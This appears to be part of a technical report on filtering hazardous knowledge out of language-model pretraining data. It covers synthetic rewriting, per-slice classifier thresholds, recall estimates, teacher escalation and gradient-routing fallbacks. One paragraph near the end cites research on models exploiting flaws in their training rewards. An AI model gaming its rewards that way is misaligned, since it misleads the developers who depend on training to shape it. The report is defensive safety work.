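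The prompt for the more successful news rewrites allowed the model to change details of the text if necessary. Such changes do little harm when the task is to recognise a sports story, but they could remove the details that make a protocol hazardous.

The compute needed for rewriting is another obstacle. Niklaus and colleagues used about 14,700 GPU-hours to generate 1.35 billion rewritten samples with a 1.7-billion-parameter model, or roughly 11 GPU-hours per million samples. At that rate, four rewrites per document would take about 44 GPU-hours per million documents, around 100 times the 0.43 hours that Godey and colleagues' small encoder needed to score a million documents.

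O'Brien, Ng and colleagues rewrote only the texts on which BERT was uncertain, which cut the number rewritten by 58% on average and kept much of the gain. This approach wouldn't suit a hazard filter whose worst misses are confident ones. The filter would never rewrite a hazardous forum post that scores 0.02, because that score indicates high confidence that the post is harmless.

### Filtering before or after synthetic rewriting

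People may reword hazardous text to get it past a filter, but ordinary data pipelines now reword text on a huge scale without that intent. Developers are running short of good web pages, so they use language models to turn existing ones into new training data. Niklaus and colleagues report that Nemotron-CC rephrased two trillion tokens. Their own dataset, FinePhrase, has 486 billion tokens of web text rewritten as maths problems, question lists, tables and step-by-step tutorials. They did not filter it by topic, so hazardous pages in the source could have passed into it in new forms.

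*Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) likens rewriting pages in clear, Wikipedia-like English to aggressive quality filtering. But rewriting can't replace a hazard filter, because a faithful rewrite keeps dangerous content and may make it easier to follow.

Pipelines differ in when they filter for quality. NVIDIA describes first scoring pages with an ensemble that includes two of the classifiers in the Wikipedia-style experiment, then sorting them into five quality levels for rewriting. *BeyondWeb* (2025) reports that language models trained on good web pages plus rewrites of good pages averaged 49.2% on benchmarks, compared with 48.6% when the rewrites came from poor pages, which is a reason to filter before rewriting.

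Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Recycling the Web*, did the reverse. They had Llama 3.3 70B rewrite every page in their starting pool, then kept the top-scoring 10% of the rewrites. About 82% of these came from pages that the usual quality filter would have discarded. Across 10,000 pages, the rank correlation between a page's quality scores before and after rewriting was only 0.18, although the scores came from two different classifiers. Discarding a page for poor quality therefore no longer keeps its content out of the training data. A developer who runs the hazard filter only on pages that passed the quality filter would never check the original pages behind most of these rewrites.

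If the hazard filter runs before rewriting, the student has the advantage of classifying the kind of text it was probably trained on. But each hazardous page it misses can then be rewritten into several more hazardous texts. Suppose a corpus has 1,000 hazardous pages and the filter catches 800. If the pipeline keeps the other 200 and also rewrites each in four formats, the training data will contain 200 + 4 × 200 = 1,000 hazardous texts, as many as before filtering.

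Filtering before rewriting also can't catch hazards that the rewriting adds. Nguyen and colleagues let their model fill gaps and expand on the original, and found that it sometimes changed the content substantially, especially when the page was short or disjointed. A vague page about a dangerous subject could correctly pass the filter, and the model could then add the missing details.

Filtering only after rewriting would catch those additions, but the student's training data may not have included tutorials or tables. If the student relies on academic style, it could miss most hazardous rewrites. Filtering both before and after rewriting is safer. At the rates above, scoring a million rewrites takes about 0.43 GPU-hours and generating them takes about 11, so the second scan adds roughly 4% to the GPU time. The samples in FinePhrase average 360 tokens, short enough for a small encoder to process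 in full.

The developer should also record which page each rewrite came from. If the student flags the tutorial version of a page but not the original, the developer can review or remove the page and all its rewrites together. This gives some of the benefit of scoring several versions without generating extra ones. The pipeline's own prompts are the best source of rewrites for a flip-rate test, because they produce the styles the filter will have to classify.

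## Setting thresholds and choosing a fallback where the classifier is weak

Because a student tends to score a hazardous Polish page lower than an equally hazardous English one, a threshold of 0.5 might catch 90% of the hazards in English and 40% in Polish. The builder can catch more of the Polish hazards by lowering the threshold for Polish pages alone, but the filter will then delete more harmless Polish pages. If it deletes too many, the builder needs a fallback.

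### One threshold for each slice

To set a threshold for a slice, the builder needs expert-labelled hazardous documents from that slice and an estimate of how many harmless documents score above each candidate threshold. An invented example is a slice of one million Polish pages, 100 of them hazardous. In practice, the builder would estimate the counts from labelled samples in several score bands.

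| Threshold | Hazardous pages removed | Harmless pages removed | Harmless pages lost per further hazard removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 40 | 500 | 12.5 |
| 0.2 | 65 | 3,000 | 100 |
| 0.05 | 85 | 20,000 | 850 |
| 0.02 | 92 | 90,000 | 10,000 |

The last column compares each row with the one above it. Lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.2 removes 25 more hazards and 2,500 more harmless pages, or 100 harmless pages for each additional hazard. A developer willing to lose up to 1,000 harmless pages per additional hazard would stop at 0.05, where recall is 0.85 and the filter deletes 2% of the slice.

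A developer can remove the most hazards for a given total loss of harmless pages by setting thresholds so that the number of harmless pages lost per additional hazard removed is the same in every slice. If the last lowering of the threshold removed 50 harmless pages per hazard in English and 5,000 in Polish, the developer could remove more hazards for the same loss by lowering the English threshold and raising the Polish one. But this rule can leave a difficult slice with very low recall, and people can get knowledge the model learned in one language by asking in that language. Setting a minimum recall for each important slice guards against this.

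Separate thresholds are necessary because the same score can correspond to different probabilities of hazard in different parts of the corpus, such as different languages or domains. If scores were accurate probabilities, one threshold would suit the whole corpus. If removing one hazardous document is worth losing k harmless ones, the filter should remove any document whose probability of being hazardous is at least 1 / (1 + k), which is about 0.001 when k is 1,000. Removing a fixed share of each language avoids the labelling needed to set separate thresholds, but assumes that hazards are equally common in every language.

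A threshold based on a few hazardous documents is uncertain. Suppose experts label a random sample of 59 of the hazardous documents in a slice, and the builder sets the threshold just below the lowest of their scores. The builder can then be 95% confident that recall on the slice is at least 0.95. If recall were lower, the chance of all 59 scoring above the threshold would be less than 0.95⁵⁹, or about 0.048. If the builder lets one of the labelled documents fall below the threshold, the same confidence requires a sample of 93 hazardous documents.

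One mislabelled document can lower such a threshold almost to zero, so a second expert should check the lowest-scoring hazards first. Few builders will find 59 hazards in every slice. For a slice with fewer, a cautious choice is the lowest threshold among similar slices the builder has tested.

### The thresholds in *Deep Ignorance*

O'Brien and colleagues used one threshold for all their sources. They trained their models in two phases, first on 500 billion tokens of web text and then on 50 billion tokens of better or more specialised text, including scientific papers, Wikipedia and question-and-answer pages. The second phase used about 89 million documents.

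| Filter in the final phase | Documents removed | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword list, then classifier at 0.5 | 2.02% | 1.8 million |
| Keyword list, then classifier at 0.0105 | 4.96% | 4.4 million |
| Keyword list alone (two or more terms) | 9.36% | 8.3 million |

They settled on 0.0105, which removed about 5% of the documents, and deliberately did little tuning to avoid overfitting. The number looks extreme, but hazards were more common in the classifier's training set (34%) than among the web pages that the list flagged (13.4%, by the teacher's labels). If the scores were accurate on the training mix, a flagged web page scoring exactly 0.0105 would have odds of

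(0.0105 / 0.9895) × (0.66 / 0.34) × (0.134 / 0.866) ≈ 0.0032,

or about one chance in 300 of being hazardous. So the threshold implies a willingness to lose roughly 300 harmless pages for the last hazard removed. The classifier's scores may not be that accurate, so this is only a guide to the scale of the trade.

The single threshold worked unevenly across sources. O'Brien and colleagues read a few removed documents from each source and judged that most of those from StackExchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, were false positives, including a question about protecting software from reverse engineering. They also suspect that translation exercises caused false alarms, because they had trained the classifier only on English. One removed example consisted of French translations, including a sentence on drought monitoring. A higher threshold for these sources might have saved many harmless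 documents, but without recall figures by source, the team couldn't estimate how many hazardous documents it would let through.

They trained one model with each combination of the two main filters and tested each model on WMDP's biology questions. In the cloze version, the model rates each answer separately. Lower scores are better in both versions, and guessing gives 25%. The last column averages four tests of general ability.

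| First phase | Final phase | Multiple choice | Cloze | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | No filter | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.1% |
| List alone | List alone | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |
| List alone | List and classifier | 34.0% | 26.8% | 57.9% |
| List and classifier | List and classifier | 35.3% | 25.7% | 57.4% |
| List and classifier | List alone | 36.8% | 25.2% | 56.2% |

Using the list alone in both phases is the strictest filter. It did best on the cloze test, but two less strict combinations did slightly better on multiple choice.

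Chance could explain both rankings. All four filtered models scored within two points of guessing on the cloze test, so it can barely show which filter removed more knowledge. On multiple choice, the best and worst filtered models are 2.8 points apart, but with 868 questions, each score has a standard error of about 1.6 points, and the table has only one model per combination. The multiple-choice tricks mentioned earlier may make the comparison even less reliable.

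Besides strictness, the filters differed in what replaced the removed documents. When the classifier ran in the final phase, the team filled the gaps with documents that the list had flagged but the classifier had approved, which kept the share of scientific text about the same. This may have protected knowledge the team wanted to keep. On MMLU, a broad exam benchmark, the two models with the list alone in the final phase scored 1.7 and 1.8 points lower than with no filter, while the other two scored 0.1 and 1.0 points lower. The higher averages for general ability come mostly from LAMBADA, a test of guessing a passage's last word, so they are weak evidence about lost knowledge.

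Adding the classifier roughly halved the removals with no clear loss of protection, so these results give a developer little reason to delete everything the list flags in the final phase. They don't show whether a threshold of 0.0105 was better than 0.5, because the team left the model it trained with the 0.5 threshold out of this comparison.

### Label errors and stricter thresholds

In their work on removing medical knowledge, Rathi and Radford tested how much classification errors matter. They normally set the threshold to maximise F1 on held-out web pages, and measured a filter by its "compute slowdown". A slowdown of 30 means the filtered model predicts medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with a thirtieth of the compute. For their largest models (1.8 billion parameters), filtering whole documents gave a slowdown of about 30, and removing individual tokens gave a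 slowdown of over 7,000.

In one experiment they flipped the classifier's decisions at random. Their best classifier already disagreed with 11% of the automatic labels, so flipping a share r of its decisions gave an error rate of

0.11 + 0.78 × r.

Flipping 5% raised the error rate from 11% to about 15%. Small increases like this sharply weakened filtering, but further errors mattered less once the rate was high. The test used models with up to 521 million parameters.

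Rathi and Radford then returned to the classifier's own decisions and made the threshold stricter. The stricter filters gave larger models a better combination of low medical and high non-medical ability. They explain that an aggressive filter removes nearly all the medical text but leaves some of everything else, and a large model can learn enough from what remains. Performance on non-medical text still fell at every model size. They conclude that even a poor classifier can filter well if it removes enough text, but they tested this with their best classifier, so a builder with a poor one shouldn't rely on it.

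Another experiment tested whether a student can become better than the labels it learns from. Researchers trained a weak classifier with 13 million parameters, used it to label fresh text, and trained a student with 224 million parameters on those labels. Students did better than their weak teacher when judging individual tokens but consistently worse when judging whole documents. Most hazard filters judge whole documents, so their builders have more reason to pay for good labels than to rely on a larger student to correct bad ones.

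Distribution shift concentrates a filter's misses in particular slices of the data, so random flips are a poor model of it. Suppose 100 dangerous methods each appear in ten documents, and a filter misses 10% of the 1,000. If the misses are random, an average of about one document per method gets through. If ten of the methods appear only in Polish patents and the filter misses all of those, the language model trains on ten documents about each of those methods and none about the other 90. It will probably learn the ten methods much better than it would from one document each, although recall is 0.90 in both cases. Lowering the threshold for the whole corpus may not help, because the missed patents could score 0.02 while most English hazards score above 0.5.

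### Sending uncertain documents to the teacher

In the Polish example, 52 hazardous and 89,500 harmless pages score between 0.02 and 0.5. The builder could have the teacher read the pages in this range and delete everything above it. If the teacher recognises 80% of the hazardous pages it reads and wrongly flags 0.5% of the harmless ones, it removes about 42 hazardous and 450 harmless pages. The filter then catches 82 hazardous pages in all and loses about 950 harmless ones. Lowering the threshold to 0.05 instead would catch 85 hazardous pages but lose 20,000 harmless ones.

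Sending one slice to the teacher takes little compute. O'Brien and colleagues used 4.45 × 10¹⁹ operations to label about 75,000 pages with a 70-billion-parameter teacher, or roughly 5.9 × 10¹⁴ per page. At that rate, labelling the 89,552 Polish pages would take 5.3 × 10¹⁹ operations, less than 0.2% of the compute for training their language model. Labelling the same share of their whole web corpus would take about 70% of that training compute, so this fallback suits a few weak slices and narrow score ranges.

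Escalation raises recall only if the teacher reads documents that the filter would otherwise keep. The second stage in *Deep Ignorance* does not read those documents. Even in the Polish example, the teacher never reads the eight hazardous documents that score below 0.02.

The teacher also has to recognise the hazards that are difficult for the student. Since the two miss some of the same hazards, the teacher's recall on these pages may be lower than its average for Polish. Anthropic tried using a prompted Claude model as a second step and it failed, so this fallback could fail too. Before relying on it, a builder should have experts label a sample of pages from the score range that will be sent to the teacher.

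### Dropping a whole slice

If the classifier barely separates hazardous from harmless text in a slice, lowering the threshold amounts to deleting documents at random. The developer may then do better to leave out the slice. The same exchange rate can guide this decision:

harmless documents lost per further hazard = harmless documents still in the slice / hazards the filter misses.

At a threshold of 0.5, dropping the Polish pages would lose about 999,400 / 60, or nearly 17,000, harmless pages for each missed hazard removed. That is too many if we accept losing at most 1,000 per hazard. Dropping a chemistry forum with 5,000 harmless posts and 50 missed hazards would lose only 100 harmless posts per hazard, so it makes sense unless the posts have some unusual value.

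Shilov and colleagues estimated how much ability a model loses when the slice removed from its training data is a large subject. They trained models with 254 million parameters on English Wikipedia and treated biology as the knowledge to remove. One filter removed only biology articles, and a stricter one also removed all articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment. They expressed each model's loss of ability as the share of training compute that an unfiltered model could do without and still perform as well.

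Removing all four subjects instead of only biology added very little protection, raising the effect on biology from 95% to 96%, but it increased the loss on the related subjects from 7% to 67%. These models were small, and a larger one might learn more biology from the medical articles, which would make the four-subject filter more useful. A developer should still try a narrower filter first, such as one that removes only the medical documents that mention listed virology terms.

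Dropping a language means the model will serve its speakers badly. It may not remove the hazardous knowledge either, since some can carry over from English, as in the Persian experiment described earlier. Dropping a language is easiest to justify when the developer doesn't intend to support it and can't find anyone to label its text.

### Training that tolerates missed hazards

The remaining fallback is to train the language model with a small part reserved for hazardous knowledge, then delete that part after training. In Shilov and colleagues' Wikipedia model, the reserved part was one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 hidden units in each layer. Text labelled hazardous updates only this part. For some text known to be harmless, they switch the reserved part off so that the rest of the model learns to work without it. All other text, including any hazards the classifier missed, trains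 the whole model normally.

This can work even when the classifier misses some text, because the labelled examples make the reserved part of the model specialise in their subject. Unlabelled text on the same subject then mostly changes that part too, so deleting it removes much of what the model learned from that text.

They tested this on the English and Spanish stories mentioned earlier, with Spanish as the knowledge to remove. When 20% of the Spanish text had no label, the model saw 144 million unlabelled Spanish tokens. After the deletion, it knew about as much Spanish as a normally trained model would have learned from 965,000 tokens:

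965,000 / 144,000,000 ≈ 0.007.

With ordinary filtering, the model would have learned from all 144 million. In the 64-million-parameter model, the largest in this test, this ratio stayed between 0.005 and 0.02 with up to 40% of the Spanish unlabelled. It was higher in smaller models. They also varied the labeller's recall and false positive rate. Filtering matched the method's removal of Spanish only at perfect recall, and the gap was especially large when recall was between 0.4 and 0.8.

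On Wikipedia, the method slowed the learning of general knowledge by about 5%. The loss on medicine, chemistry and the environment was 38%, compared with 7% and 67% for the two filters. It removed slightly more biology than either filter (99%). Restoring the removed knowledge by fine-tuning took 92 million tokens of biology text, the same as for the stricter filter.

The Spanish test has the same weakness as Rathi and Radford's flips, because its unlabelled text was chosen at random. The missed stories were just like the labelled ones, which made it easy for the reserved part to absorb them. Nobody knows whether a missed Polish forum post would mostly update the same part if all the labelled hazards were English papers. The errors in the Wikipedia labels were natural, but they too were limited to one language and one kind of document.

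A newer version of the idea has worked in larger models. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) gave each subject a separate removable module. They tested an 800-million-parameter model on virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare programming language. With complete labels, removing a module worked about as well as filtering its subject out of the training text, and the two methods stayed close in models of up to 5 billion parameters. When only part of the text had labels, removing modules eliminated the targeted abilities far better than filtering did.

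Some evidence on systematic misses comes from a more distant task, stopping models from exploiting flaws in how their training rewards them. Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, found that a similar method still worked when their detector caught some kinds of exploit and never caught others. This makes it more plausible that the approach could cope with a classifier that consistently misses hazards in one genre or language, but a builder would have to test that directly.

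Only a developer who controls pretraining can use this fallback, so it doesn't help someone who publishes a filtered dataset. It is most attractive when the classifier misses many hazards that resemble the labelled ones and the developer can accept a loss of around 5% in training efficiency. The developer also has to secure or destroy the full model, because the hazardous knowledge stays in its weights until the deletion.

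### What to recheck when the corpus changes

A threshold applies to one student and one kind of text. Retraining the student can shift all its scores, so the builder has to set every threshold again, even if the corpus hasn't changed.

For a new crawl of familiar sites, the first check is whether the filter removes about the same share of each slice as before. Suppose it removed 1,000 of a million Polish pages last time and 1,300 of a million this time. Chance alone would rarely change the count by more than about 100, so something in the text or its processing has changed. Labelling a sample of the removed pages will show whether hazards have become more common or the filter is raising more false alarms. A steady share is weaker evidence that nothing has changed, because new hazards that score 0.02 stay in the data and don't raise the share removed. The builder therefore also needs to label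 new samples from the low score bands, including pages on events or techniques newer than the training data.

A new source has no threshold of its own, even if it looks like an old one. Until experts have labelled enough of it to set one, the builder can keep the source out of the corpus or use a cautious threshold from a similar source. The builder also needs to check the source's typical document length and text extraction software, since both can change the scores.

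For a new language, the builder should first have experts check the teacher. If it misses 40% of the hazards, the builder can't rely on its labels or on escalating pages to it, and needs expert labels or a better teacher. Next, the builder should score harmless pages in the language to see whether the student rates all of them unusually high or low, then find enough hazards to set a threshold. The builder should also revisit any earlier decision to drop a slice or send it to the teacher, because both depend on how many hazards the slice contains and how many the current student misses.
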